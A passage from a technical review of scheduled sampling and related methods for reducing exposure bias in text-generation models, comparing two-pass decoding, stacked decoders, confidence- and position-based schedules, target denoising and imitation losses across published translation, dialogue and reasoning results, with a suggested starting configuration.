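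The nine-point drop with single top words is strange because the mixture at α = 10 is often almost identical to the top word, yet that run scored 29.25. The two inputs differ mainly where several words are nearly tied, which is also where the top word is most likely to be wrong, so the mixture may help by not committing to one word in those cases. But whole words can't be harmful in themselves, because Duckworth and colleagues fed their dialogue model sampled whole tokens and got a small gain at moderate values of p. Mihaylova and Martins used a linear schedule and noticed that quality fell quickly whenever p rose fast, but they don't give the schedule's settings. The nine-point drop needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions from it, because it is so far from the closest comparable result.

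Passing gradients through the first pass made results worse every time, the opposite of what happened in the recurrent network. Mihaylova and Martins saw these models start to get worse early in training and suspect that they needed more teacher forcing first. Another possible reason is that the loss covers only the second pass, so nothing requires the first pass to put a sensible guess into the mixture. Training can turn the mixture into whatever signal helps the second pass most, and that signal is useless in generation, where the model reads whole words. In all four comparisons, the damage was greater at α = 10 than at α = 1, which fits this explanation because α multiplies the gradient that flows back through the mixture when words are nearly tied.

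### More than one sampling pass

Duckworth and colleagues generalise the procedure to K sampling passes before the pass that supplies the loss. They draw whole tokens and pass no gradient through the draws. Sampling pass number k does the following:

1. Read the text that the previous pass produced. (The first pass reads the gold text.)
2. Draw a new token at every position, in parallel.
3. At each position, use the new token with probability p and the gold token otherwise.
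4. Leave the first k − 1 tokens as they were.

With K = 1 this is two-pass decoding. The last rule is needed for the theorem that if p = 1 and K is at least the sequence length T, the final text has exactly the same distribution as text the model samples freely. An invented run with p = 1 shows why.

| Sampling pass | Reads | Produces | Settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I took a long | We took the break time | We |
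| 2 | We took the break | We went the train early | We went |
| 3 | We went the train | We went to wrong station | We went to |
| 4 | We went to wrong | We went to the places | We went to the |
| 5 | We went to the | We went to the beach | We went to the beach |

The first word depends on no earlier word, so it is a proper sample after one pass, and the procedure then freezes it. If that word is "We", the model draws the second word after the frozen "We" in pass 2, so the second word is a proper sample too. Each further pass freezes one more word. Without freezing, pass 2 might change "We" to "They" while the rest of the line still followed from "We". The same argument works for smaller p, where each frozen word is chosen at random between the gold word and a sample drawn after the frozen prefix, exactly as in sequential scheduled sampling.

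As a rule of thumb, computing the gradients takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes as long as three forward passes, and each sampling pass adds one more. If teacher forcing runs at 47 steps a second, training with K sampling passes should run at 47 × 3/(3 + K) steps a second, which is close to the measured speeds.

| Sampling passes (K) | Predicted steps a second | Measured steps a second |
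|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 35 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 27 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 17 |
| 7 | 14.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 10 |

In *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021) also report that their two-pass method takes about 1.3 times as long to train as teacher forcing. They found that taking the replacement words from a beam search, as the sentence oracle does, was about four times slower than their method.

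Using the theorem to train on free-running text takes a lot of compute. A 512-token output requires 512 passes, and the formula gives 0.27 steps a second, only about twice the speed of the sequential procedure. The theorem also applies at p = 1, where the dialogue scores fell sharply. Duckworth and colleagues settled on a single pass with p = 0.5.

### How far the mixture is from real model output

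In a single pass, every prediction follows gold text, so the replacements include only mistakes that the model makes when everything before them is correct. Compounding error consists of mistakes caused by earlier mistakes, which a single pass cannot produce.

A prediction made from gold text has a dependence depth of one, a prediction made from text that includes such a prediction has a depth of two, and so on. Each sampling pass reads the output of the previous one and adds at most one level, so K passes reach a depth of at most K. In free-running generation, the 500th token has a depth of 500. Sequential scheduled sampling with p = 0.5 would put about 250 of the model's own tokens before it, each drawn after the earlier ones. Ten parallel passes reach a depth of at most ten, at roughly a fifth of the speed of teacher forcing.

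The mixture is also milder than p suggests. Liu and colleagues observed that about 70% of the predictions for their English–German training data were the same as the gold token. If a is that share, the share of input tokens that really change is

p × (1 − a) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

Even at p = 1, only 30% of tokens would be altered. In a 30-token sentence at p = 0.5, the procedure replaces 15 tokens, but only four or five of the replacements differ from the originals. If the altered tokens fall independently, 85% of them come straight after an unaltered one, and a run of five altered tokens starts at only about one position in 13,000 (0.15^5). Two-pass training therefore includes almost nothing like the bad stretches in the two-state model, which lasted 20 tokens on average with a recovery rate of 0.05.

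These figures are rough. Errors cluster in hard passages, so real runs will be somewhat longer. The 70% also applies to the model's top predictions, while sampled tokens usually match the gold text less often. But some of the altered tokens are good synonyms, so the share of real mistakes is below 15%.

Some recent transformers face the same problem for a different reason. They feed the internal state from one token back into the bottom of the network at the next token, so exact training would again have to go one token at a time. Their developers use repeated parallel passes instead. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) gives the corresponding limit: k passes train the feedback over k − 1 token steps. In its model, the state and the validation loss stopped changing after only three passes. *The Temporal Residual* (2026), however, reports that models trained with few passes did well at that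 number of passes but got worse as the calculation approached the exact sequential one used in generation. The final method uses six passes, with gradients through the last two.

The number of tokens that each extra pass makes exact depends on how far ahead the fed-back information first has an effect. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) gains 129 exact response tokens per pass because the fed-back state only affects tokens at least that far ahead. In scheduled sampling, a sampled word affects the very next token, so each pass gains only one. All of these models also keep gold tokens in the input and feed back only the internal state. That state can settle after a few passes, whereas one different sampled word may change every word after it.

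### Decoder-only models

Mihaylova and Martins used a model with a separate encoder and decoder. Most current language models have only a decoder, which reads the prompt and the response as one sequence, so two-pass decoding works somewhat differently in them.

The mixing step should leave the prompt unchanged. At inference the model receives the prompt rather than generating it, so replacing prompt tokens would train the model for a situation that never arises. The step therefore needs a mask that allows replacements only in the response. The loss normally covers only the response too.

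The predictions also have to move one place to the right, because the output at position i is a guess at token i + 1. The guess at the first word of the response therefore comes from the last position of the prompt. Without the shift, each guess would sit in the position from which the model must predict that same token. If 70% of the guesses matched the true tokens, the model would soon learn to copy its input, and the training loss would be misleadingly low.

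Memory matters more in large models. A training pass stores intermediate results to compute gradients, but a pass that only supplies replacement words doesn't need them. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), which applies two-pass training to models that fill in masked words in any order, turns off gradient tracking for the first pass because its output serves only as data. *Full-bandwidth transformer* keeps the gradients through all its passes and uses more memory as a result. Whole-word replacement carries over only one token ID per position.

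Few results have been published for text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Open-domain Dialogue Generation through Learning Pattern Information between Contexts and Responses*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on two collections of everyday conversations and replaced only tokens in the responses. Adding scheduled sampling to plain GPT-2 lowered the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference reply, from 18.790 to 18.264 on one collection and from 19.095 to 17.911 on the other. Their complete system outperformed GPT-2, mostly because of a separate component that learns how replies relate to their contexts.

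Their choice of replacement may be partly to blame. They average the embeddings of the five most probable words without weighting them, so even when the model assigns 95% probability to the correct word, that word makes up only a fifth of the new input. Mihaylova and Martins weight the five words by their scores, which keeps the input close to the embedding of a single word when the prediction is confident.

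### Stacked decoders

*TeaForN* (Goodman, Ding and Soricut, 2020) describes a related method that stacks several decoders during training and needs no coin flips or schedule. The bottom decoder does ordinary teacher forcing. The next one reads the bottom decoder's output vectors in place of word embeddings and predicts one word further ahead, with the position signal moved forward by one to match. After "I took", for example, the bottom decoder has to predict "a", and the one above it has to predict "long" from the vector the bottom one produced. Each further decoder's loss counts for less, by a factor λ, and only the bottom decoder remains at the end of training.

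The gradient flows through the whole stack, so the bottom decoder learns which wrong predictions do little harm to later ones. For example, "the" is about as useful as "a" for predicting "long", so the extra loss penalises it less than a word that doesn't help predict "long". A stack of three decoders makes two predictions in a row beyond the gold text, so the depth limit applies here too.

On English-to-French translation, a large transformer improved from 42.33 to 42.73 BLEU with two stacked decoders and to 42.43 with three. On English-to-German, the gain was at most 0.1. Goodman and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gains. Training the baseline for 1.5 times as many steps, to match the computing time, didn't improve it. Blanking out random input words, an ordinary form of regularisation, helped German and hurt French, the reverse of the pattern with stacked decoders. Stacking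 also reduced the need for beam search. With a beam of two, the stacked model scored 42.6 on French, higher than the baseline with any beam up to eight.

I would be wrong to credit all of this to exposure bias, though, and one comparison speaks against it.

 

Goodman and colleagues also trained smaller models in which the stacked decoders had separate parameters. In these models, the decoder that generates the final text receives only gold tokens during training. On French with greedy decoding, it still gained 0.12 points, the same as the version with shared parameters, so that gain must come from learning to look ahead. On German, sharing parameters helped slightly, scoring 27.16 against 27.02 with separate parameters and 26.96 for the baseline. With a beam of four, the gains in these smaller models disappeared.

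For summarisation, PEGASUS, a pre-trained summariser, was trained with three decoders. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest matching word sequence, rose from 41.11 to 41.32 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 36.24 to 36.54 on headlines. The baselines are PEGASUS's published scores, not a matched rerun. Training speed fell by 37% with two decoders and 50% with three, while memory use rose by 4% and 20%, respectively. *GeoGAE* (2026), a system that compresses and reconstructs graphs, trains its decoder with a similar stack of decoders, but every level must output the same complete sequence.

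### Frozen copies and latent inputs

In ordinary two-pass training, the replacement words come from a model that changes at every step. In *GenTSE*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) take them from a frozen model instead. Their system extracts one person's voice from a recording of two people talking. One decoder-only model generates tokens for the content of the speech, and another converts these into tokens for the sound. After ordinary training, they copy both models and freeze the originals. They then train the copies with the frozen models' teacher-forced predictions in place of all the gold tokens, which amounts to p = 1 with no schedule.

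| Further training | Steps (content / sound model) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.7% |
| Teacher forcing | 12,000 / 6,000 | 18.9% |
| Teacher forcing until it stopped improving | 20,000 / 20,000 | 18.4% |
| Frozen-copy predictions | 12,000 / 6,000 | 17.2% |

The error rate measures how much automatic transcripts of the extracted speech differ from those of the original. The longer teacher-forcing run serves as a control and shows that most of the improvement came from further training at a lower learning rate. The frozen copy accounts for the last 1.2 points. Full replacement probably works here because the recording continually provides information about what comes next, which is also why always sampling worked on TIMIT. The predictions also all follow gold tokens, so they never drift far. The sound model still trains on gold content tokens but has to use predicted ones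 later, so one mismatch remains.

A frozen copy can also save computation. If it always gives its top prediction, its output for a training example never changes, so a developer could compute it once and then train at the normal speed. The drawback is that the model trains on the mistakes of an older version of itself.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two passes to train a model that does part of its reasoning without words. In latent mode, the model picks no token, and a small adapter converts its last internal state into the next input. Teacher forcing supplies gold-token embeddings at these positions, but the model never receives them when it is in use. So the first pass runs on gold embeddings and records the adapter's outputs, and the second pass takes those outputs as input at every latent position. The loss compares the model's outputs with the gold tokens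 at text positions and with the gold embeddings at latent positions.

The ablation measures the percentage of problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solves in two mathematics competitions and a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on text | 30.8 | 31.7 | 83.8 |
| Latent format only | 20.6 | 19.8 | 62.4 |
| With a teacher-forced adapter | 23.8 | 22.5 | 73.8 |
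| With two-pass training added | 32.5 | 31.7 | 84.2 |

The last stage adds about nine or ten points on each test and brings the latent model level with the text model. The stages follow one another in a single training run, so the last one also benefits from extra training and from updating the model and adapter together. A stage of equal length with gold embeddings would have separated these effects. Still, the gain is far larger than any that two-pass training has produced in translation.

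Zou and colleagues argue that latent inputs should need scheduled sampling more than text tokens do. A sampled token always comes from the vocabulary, so its embedding is familiar from training even when the token is wrong. A latent vector can be slightly off in a way that never occurred in training, and the error feeds into the next vector, over spans of tens to hundreds of steps. They therefore keep the gold tokens at text positions. Their argument doesn't address errors in meaning, since a wrong digit in a calculation is a familiar token but can still make the answer wrong.

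## How many tokens to replace, when and where

A developer who trains with two passes must still decide how long to use gold tokens alone, how far and how fast to raise the replacement probability p, and which tokens to replace. Duckworth and colleagues published the most detailed tuning results, for a small dialogue model they trained for 50,000 steps from five random starting points per setting. Their default was p = 0.5 with one sampling pass, an exponential schedule and a 25,000-step warm-up. Each table row after the first two changes one part of that default.

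| Setting | Mean BLEU | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 14.11 | 14.62 |
| Default | 14.55 | 14.74 |
| p = 0.25 | 14.13 | 14.50 |
| p = 0.75 | 14.06 | 14.32 |
| p = 1 | 5.63 | 6.24 |
| Warm-up of 10,000 steps | 14.24 | 14.88 |
| Warm-up of 30,000 steps | 14.66 | 14.98 |
| Warm-up of 40,000 steps | 14.73 | 15.38 |
| Linear schedule | 14.49 | 14.76 |
| Inverse sigmoid schedule | 14.30 | 14.66 |
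| 2 sampling passes | 14.60 | 14.75 |
| 5 sampling passes | 14.33 | 14.70 |
| 10 sampling passes | 14.55 | 15.21 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain over teacher forcing of 1.6 BLEU, or 11.5%, which cannot be derived from this table. The best mean is 0.62 above the teacher-forcing mean. Even the best single run, at 15.38, is only 1.27 above the teacher-forcing mean and 0.76 above the best teacher-forced run. A 1.6-point gain equals 11.5% only if the baseline is about 13.9, which is lower than the published baseline.

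The smaller gains are not much larger than the spread between runs. Excluding p = 1, the best of five runs is on average 0.42 above the mean. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.36, and the difference between two five-run means has a standard error of about 0.23. The default's gain of 0.44 is about two standard errors. The default differs from the 40,000-step warm-up by 0.18, which is less than one standard error.

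All 14 settings with p = 0.5 (including a few not in the table above) beat teacher forcing, by 0.39 points on average. They share one baseline, so if it scored low by chance, all 14 gains are overstated, but a real gain of a few tenths of a point still seems likely.

### Warm-up and final p

The warm-up results suggest starting late. With a warm-up of 40,000 steps, the model trains at the full replacement rate for only the last fifth of its training, yet this setting had the highest mean. A late start may help because the model's predictions are better by then and the mismatched targets that Huszár criticised have less time to do harm.

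Step counts don't carry over from one project to another. Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty (2023), in *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, point out that the same English-to-French model needed about 300,000 updates in one project and 90,000 in another, which used larger batches. It is safer to start replacing tokens when the validation score levels off than at a fixed step.

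The dialogue model did best with a final p of 0.5 and collapsed at 1. Duckworth and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 50-million-parameter model that generates small images. They scored it by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Teacher forcing scored 52.39, while scheduled sampling scored 64.88 at p = 0.1, 48.85 at 0.25, 41.47 at 0.5, 43.38 at 0.75 and 98.38 at 1. The bad result at 0.1 doesn't fit the trend, and it's hard to tell whether it is noise because they don't report the spread between runs.

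Token-by-token sampling tolerates less replacement than two-pass training. On the dialogue task it scored 14.35 at p = 0.25, 13.84 at 0.5, 12.97 at 0.75 and 3.95 at 1. These are single runs, but the drop at 0.75 is well outside the noise. The sequential procedure probably needs a lower p because it lets the model's errors build on each other, whereas a single parallel pass generates every replacement from a gold prefix. A value of p from an old recurrent-network paper is therefore a poor guide for two-pass training.

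Tuning also doesn't guarantee a gain. On English-to-German translation, a 210-million-parameter transformer scored 28.74 with teacher forcing and 28.57 when the second half of training used p = 0.5. Duckworth and colleagues tried other warm-ups and other values of p, and none helped.

How much replacement a model can tolerate depends partly on what replaces the gold token. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with position-based schedules, always replacing the gold token lowered English-to-German BLEU only from 27.10 to 26.52. They fed the second pass a probability-weighted mixture of embeddings, so the input usually included some of the correct word's embedding even when the top prediction was wrong. Li and colleagues, who replaced every gold token in speech, generated the replacements with a frozen copy of the model to avoid the instability of updating both models together.

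### Shape and number of passes

The shape of the schedule hardly seems to matter. On the dialogue task, the exponential schedule did best and the inverse sigmoid worst, but they were only 0.25 points apart. The inverse sigmoid did best in Liu and colleagues' work on confidence-aware sampling, where English-to-German validation scores were 27.65 for inverse sigmoid, 27.60 for exponential and 27.56 for linear, against 27.10 for teacher forcing. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) also preferred the inverse sigmoid in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*.

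Halfway through the 300,000 sampling steps, Liu and colleagues' settings give a p of 80% for the linear schedule, 78% for the exponential and 8% for the inverse sigmoid. Despite this difference, the three schedules finish within 0.09 points of each other, so a developer can reasonably pick the simplest one and tune something else.

Extra sampling passes didn't measurably help either, at least on this task, though in theory they should expose the model to more realistic errors. The best run improved from 14.74 with one pass to 15.21 with ten, but the mean stayed at 14.55, and training was much slower.

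### Replacing more tokens later in the output

All the schedules so far use the same p for the first token of a sentence as for the last. Liu and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because a model's errors become more frequent as it writes. They let p rise with the decoding step t:

p_t = 1 − k^t

With their setting for translation, k = 0.99, p is 9.6% at position 10, 39.5% at position 50 and 63.4% at position 100. These values stay the same throughout training. A second version, the composite schedule, lets them grow with the training step as well. If f(i) is the ordinary schedule's probability of keeping a gold token at training step i, and g(t) = k^t is the probability of keeping one at position t, the composite keeps it with probability

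g(t · (1 − f(i)))

The factor 1 − f(i) is the ordinary schedule's replacement probability. It multiplies the token's position, so early in training every token counts as near the start of the sentence.

| Position | Composite p when 1 − f(i) = 0 | Composite p when 1 − f(i) = 0.5 | Composite p when 1 − f(i) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

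Simpler combinations did worse than the composite, which scored 28.37 on validation data. Multiplying f(i) by g(t) scored 27.65 and averaging the two probabilities scored 28.06, both below the 28.16 of the position schedule alone. The product replaces too many tokens, with a p of 70% at position 50 halfway through the ordinary schedule. The average already gives a p of 32% at position 100 on the first sampling step.

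On the English-to-German test set, the standard-size transformer scored 27.90 with teacher forcing, 28.40 with the ordinary schedule, 28.83 with the position schedule and 28.98 with the composite. With a larger transformer on Chinese-to-English, however, the composite scored slightly lower than the position schedule (26.10 against 26.23).

To test whether the direction matters, Liu and colleagues reversed the position schedule, so that p starts near 100% and falls along the sentence. The table gives their validation scores and the average p that each schedule implies for a 30-token sentence.

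| Schedule | Average p over 30 tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0% | 27.10 |
| Always replace | 100% | 26.52 |
| Uniform, p = 0.5 | 50% | 27.48 |
| Exponential, rising with position | 14% | 28.16 |
| Exponential, reversed | 86% | 27.25 |

(The paper's text puts the rising schedule 1.64 points above no replacement. The scores give 1.06, and 1.64 is the distance from always replacing.)

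Reversing the schedule lowered the score by 0.91 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training should imitate the way real errors accumulate. But the reversal also raises the share of tokens replaced from about 14% to about 86% in a sentence of this length. The uniform schedule, at 50%, falls between them in both replacement rate and score. The results would look much the same if position didn't matter and translation worked best with little replacement. Testing a uniform schedule with p = 0.14 would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

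Another result from Liu and colleagues weakens the argument from realism. They measured the model's actual error rate at each position and used it as p. This should have been the most realistic schedule, yet it did no better than the exponential formula. They blame their error measure, which counts matching words. That is a reasonable explanation, since the measure depends heavily on a single reference wording.

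Lin and colleagues later ran the released code with its recommended settings and found a gain of only 0.4 points on English-to-German (29.6, against 29.2 for their own teacher-forced transformer) and a loss of 0.1 on English-to-French (42.8 against 42.9). Liu and colleagues had reported gains of 1.26 and 1.24 points for the composite on a transformer of the same size. Lin and colleagues were testing a rival method and had stronger baselines, but one would expect a robust gain to hold up better.

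### Replacing tokens where the model is confident

Confidence-aware sampling, also by Liu and colleagues, replaces tokens according to the model's confidence instead of a schedule. Confidence is measured by the probability that the first pass already gives each gold token after its gold prefix. If the confidence for the token at position t is above 0.9, the model's own prediction replaces the gold token at position t − 1 in the input. Otherwise, the gold token stays. The aim is to give the model correct inputs for words it still predicts poorly, and to train it with less reliable inputs for words it predicts well.

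Most predictions match the gold token, so substituting them changes nothing. Liu and colleagues' extension therefore adds a second confidence threshold. When confidence exceeds 0.95, the model receives a random token from the same target sentence instead of its own prediction.

Suppose the first pass gives the words of "I took a long walk" these invented probabilities:

| Word to predict | Confidence | Word the second pass reads just before it |
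|---|---|---|
| took | 0.93 | "We", the model's guess, instead of "I" |
| a | 0.40 | "took", gold |
| long | 0.30 | "a", gold |
| walk | 0.97 | "took", a random word, instead of "long" |

In the second pass, the model reads "We took a took" and has to predict "took a long walk". A gold token just before a difficult word doesn't make that word's whole prefix gold, because the model also conditions on earlier tokens, as it does on "We" when it predicts "a".

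Confidence-aware sampling scored 28.80 on the English-to-German test set without random tokens and 28.91 with them. The baseline and the ordinary schedule scored 27.90 and 28.40, the same as in the work on position, so the two sets of results can be compared, and confidence-aware sampling and the composite schedule are practically level. A more elaborate estimate of confidence, which averages several passes with parts of the network randomly switched off, raised the computation needed for training from about 1.3 to 2.7 times that of teacher forcing, but improved the validation score by at most 0.05 points.

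The contribution of the random tokens is less clear. The version without them scores 28.15 in one validation table but 28.00 in another, where the version with them scores 28.15. The French baseline also differs between the group's two papers, at 39.90 in one and 40.30 in the other, although the model, data and number of steps appear to be the same. This unexplained difference of 0.4 points is as large as many of the gains in this literature.

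There is also good reason to doubt that this method works by reducing exposure bias. Liu and colleagues compared it with self-paced learning, which uses the model's confidence to weight the loss and never feeds the model its own predictions. Self-paced learning scored 28.85, slightly higher than confidence-aware sampling without random tokens. Much of the benefit may come from treating easy and difficult words differently, whether or not the model is fed its own predictions.

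Anyone copying the thresholds should first count how many positions exceed them, because a threshold of 0.95 may select very few if the model was trained with label smoothing. Many translation systems use label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the gold token to the rest of the vocabulary. With the common setting of 0.1, the loss pushes the gold token's probability towards about 0.9 instead of 1.

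### Random tokens without a second pass

The random tokens come from target denoising, which Meng, Yan and colleagues (2020) developed for an annual translation competition and describe in *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT20*. They leave 70% of the sentence pairs unchanged. In the other 30%, they give each target token that the decoder reads a 15% chance of being replaced by a random token from the same sentence, which alters slightly less than 4.5% of all input tokens. The replacements look a little like repeated words and wrong word order. Because they don't depend on the model, each training step needs only one pass.

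Meng and colleagues compared target denoising with two-pass scheduled sampling at p = 0.5, while adapting large Chinese-to-English systems to news text. These are the best validation scores for three decoder designs:

| Decoder design | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-pass scheduled sampling | Target denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer | 38.49 | 38.76 | 38.88 |
| Wider transformer | 38.31 | 38.84 | 38.92 |
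| Average-attention transformer | 38.38 | 38.93 | 38.63 |

Target denoising was slightly better than ordinary scheduled sampling in two cases and worse in the third. In Liu and colleagues' English-to-German comparison, it scored 28.55, against 28.40 for ordinary scheduled sampling. Bengio and colleagues' captioning experiment had already suggested that part of the benefit comes from noise. In translation, a small amount of noise seems to account for most of the ordinary schedule's gain.

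The newer schedules added little to very strong systems. In *WeChat Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT21* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), adding the position schedule to a version of label smoothing raised English-to-Chinese BLEU from 49.95 to 50.20 and English-to-German from 39.32 to 39.40. Confidence-aware sampling reached 50.17 and 39.42. For Japanese, in either direction, both methods changed the score by at most 0.04 points, and target denoising did slightly better than either. The team reported the highest score for each method, so the ranking is unreliable, but it's fairly clear that all the differences are small.

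### Letting accuracy set the amount

Lin and colleagues wanted a schedule that adjusts itself to the task. For each training sentence of length T, they run a teacher-forced pass and measure its accuracy, the share of top predictions that match the gold token. They then draw a random number between 0 and accuracy × T, multiply it by a constant β, and replace that many tokens, at random positions, with the model's predictions. With T = 30, an accuracy of 70% and β = 0.5, they replace between 0 and about 10 tokens, and 5 on average. Since 30% of the predictions are wrong, only one or two of those 5 replacements differ from the gold token. An untrained model has an accuracy near zero, so training begins with almost no replacements, which serves as a warm-up. Starting from a teacher-forced model rather than from scratch raised the validation score by only 0.1 points.

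The second part of the method is an imitation loss. The model makes one set of predictions from gold tokens and another from the mixture, and the loss penalises the difference between them:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | mixed prefix, X) + α Σ KL(P_gold,t ‖ P_mixed,t)

P_gold,t is the model's distribution for position t after the gold prefix, and P_mixed,t is its distribution after the mixed prefix. Training treats P_gold,t as fixed. This approach resembles Li and Lu's mixed loss, but the extra target is a full distribution instead of one word. It has the same weakness, because the extra target still comes from the gold prefix.

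With α and β both at 0.5, a large transformer improved as follows:

| Training | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Ordinary schedule | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| Accuracy-based schedule | 29.6 | 43.0 |
| Accuracy-based schedule with imitation loss | 30.1 | 43.4 |

The new schedule is no better than a tuned ordinary one, but it takes less tuning, since any β from 0.25 to 1 scored between 27.05 and 27.14 on validation data. Most of the improvement comes from the imitation loss, which may work partly as regularisation. It spread out the model's predictions, raising their average entropy from 1.79 to 2.22, and Lin and colleagues compare it to an adaptive form of label smoothing.

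They also fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on Wikipedia, one of the few tests on a decoder-only model. To provoke repetition, they repeated the last word of each prompt ten times. This raised their measure of repetition in the continuation by 30.6 with teacher forcing, 19.0 with ordinary scheduled sampling, 11.2 with the accuracy-based schedule and 3.7 with the full method, which adds the imitation loss to that schedule. Perplexity on gold text was 13.4 with teacher forcing and worse with the other three, at 14.3, 14.7 and 13.9 in the same order. With normal prompts, the continuations were about equally close to human text, scoring 71.9 with teacher forcing, 72.5 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 73.1 with the full method, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 points. The full method clearly helped the model recover from a damaged prompt, but it's uncertain whether it improved ordinary writing.

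### Replacing a label instead of a token

When one early decision affects everything after it, it makes sense to replace the decision as a whole. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained T5 encoder–decoder transformers to read a nurse's notes from a telephone consultation, choose one of 12 recommendations, such as "Go to ED Now", and explain the choice. Under ordinary training, the model learns to write explanations from the correct label, but in use it has to explain the label it predicted.

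The replacement probability applies only to the label. It stays at zero for the first 5% of training, then rises linearly to 90% about 59% of the way through. The tokens of the explanation remain gold throughout, so the method does not address errors there.

With scheduled sampling, a medium-sized model scored 59.92 F1 on choosing the label, compared with 57.28 without it. The explanations barely changed, with BLEU at 22.74 and 22.59. This is surprising because the method is meant to improve explanations, and the model's input contains no predicted label when it chooses one. Any effect on the label must come through the shared parameters. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no biomedical questions, the label scores were 68.02 with scheduled sampling and 68.06 without it. The BLEU score for explanations rose from 3.07 to 3.55, but the test set had only 82 questions.

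The target problem is worse for whole labels. If the model predicts home care for a patient who needs an ambulance, the input includes "home care" but the target is still the explanation for the ambulance. Training then teaches the model to ignore its own answer and explain the right one, so its explanation doesn't match its decision. Hasan and colleagues did find that their model's explanations fit its predictions better than those of other fine-tuned models, with a rating of 4.37 out of 5 compared with 4.09 for the next-best model of that size. But these ratings came from another language model, and they don't report the rating without scheduled sampling.

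Replacement can also be limited to the most recent part of the input. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts the next state of a simulated reactor accident from several earlier states. Training replaces only the measurements in the latest state, with p rising to 0.5 over eight passes through the data. This keeps the compute needed for training low, but the model is never trained on a long run of its own predictions.

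### A starting configuration

These settings are reasonable for a first experiment. They come mostly from small models and translation systems, so they are less certain for a large language model.

| Choice | Starting value | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Teacher forcing until the validation score levels off | A late start did at least as well as an early one |
| Final p | 0.5, then 0.25 for comparison | Avoid p = 1 unless the source determines each output token |
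| Shape | Linear rise over half the remaining steps | No shape is reliably better |
| Sampling passes | One, with no gradient through it | Extra passes cost time and brought no clear gain |
| Positions | Uniform, in the response only | Try a position schedule as a second experiment |
| Replacement | A sampled token or a weighted mixture of embeddings | Single top words did badly in one translation study |
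| Unit | One token | Use a whole label if later text depends on it |

A position schedule needs a new k for each output length. With k = 0.99, p reaches 99% by position 500, so the rest of a long answer would consist almost entirely of predictions. To reach a chosen p at position n, set

k = (1 − p)^(1/n)

Reaching p = 0.5 at position 1,000 requires a k of about 0.9993. Liu and colleagues used k = 0.999 for summaries of up to 512 tokens, which gives p = 0.4 at position 512.

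Two control runs are worth doing. One continues teacher forcing for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The other uses target denoising, which needs no second pass and may well give the same benefit. It is best to repeat every run from at least three random starting points and to choose between checkpoints by their free-running score. The checkpoint for the nuclear-accident model was instead chosen for the lowest error on true inputs, a rule that would have picked the worst model in Bengio and colleagues' speech experiment.

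### Signs of too much or too little replacement

Too much replacement makes a model worse at using a correct prefix. Korakakis and Vlachos tested this by feeding gold prefixes to German-to-English transformers at test time. The teacher-forced model scored 34.08 BLEU with its own prefixes and 35.96 with gold ones. The scheduled-sampling model did slightly better with its own prefixes, at 34.65, but fell to 29.84 with gold ones. Vietnamese-to-English showed the same pattern. They also traced how much each prediction depended on the source sentence and on the earlier output, and found that scheduled sampling shifted the balance towards the source, as Huszár's analysis would suggest. They consider this useful in translation, where the source is always correct, but a model that writes from a short prompt can't compensate in this way.

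Their remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ_j,gold)²

Here θ_j is a model parameter, θ_j,gold is its value after teacher forcing, F_j estimates how much predictions from gold prefixes depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still adapt to its own prefixes, but mainly through parameters that have little effect on predictions from gold prefixes. Averaged over five runs, the German-to-English score rose from 34.65 to 35.19, and three other language pairs gained about half a point each. Lowering p or shortening the sampling stage is simpler, so it is worth trying first.

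Other warning signs are a sharp rise in perplexity on gold text, a free-running score that starts to fall soon after replacement begins, and doubled words like Daumé's "The bird bird". A small rise in perplexity, like GPT-2's, is normal.

With too little replacement, the second pass is nearly the same as the first. The easiest check is to count the input tokens that change, not the positions selected for replacement. Target denoising has an effect at about 4%, so a share far below that is probably too low. If the share is too low, the loss on mixed prefixes will be almost equal to the loss on gold ones, and training will not narrow the gap between gold and free-running accuracy. If that gap was already close to zero before training, raising p will not help.

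## Training on whole sequences the model generates

Scheduled sampling keeps the gold targets and, when run in parallel passes, stays close to the gold text. In on-policy training, the model generates a complete output as it would in use, and the training update is computed from that output. The prefix at token 500 then consists of 499 tokens that the model generated one after another, so the depth limit of two-pass decoding no longer applies.

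When the model generates the whole sequence, the gold target no longer applies. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model writes "We went to the beach", the reference doesn't show what should follow "We went". The methods below differ mainly in what they use instead of the gold target. Some score the finished text, some compare the model's own writing with its behaviour on real text, and some use a stronger model's next-token probabilities.

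### A score for the finished text

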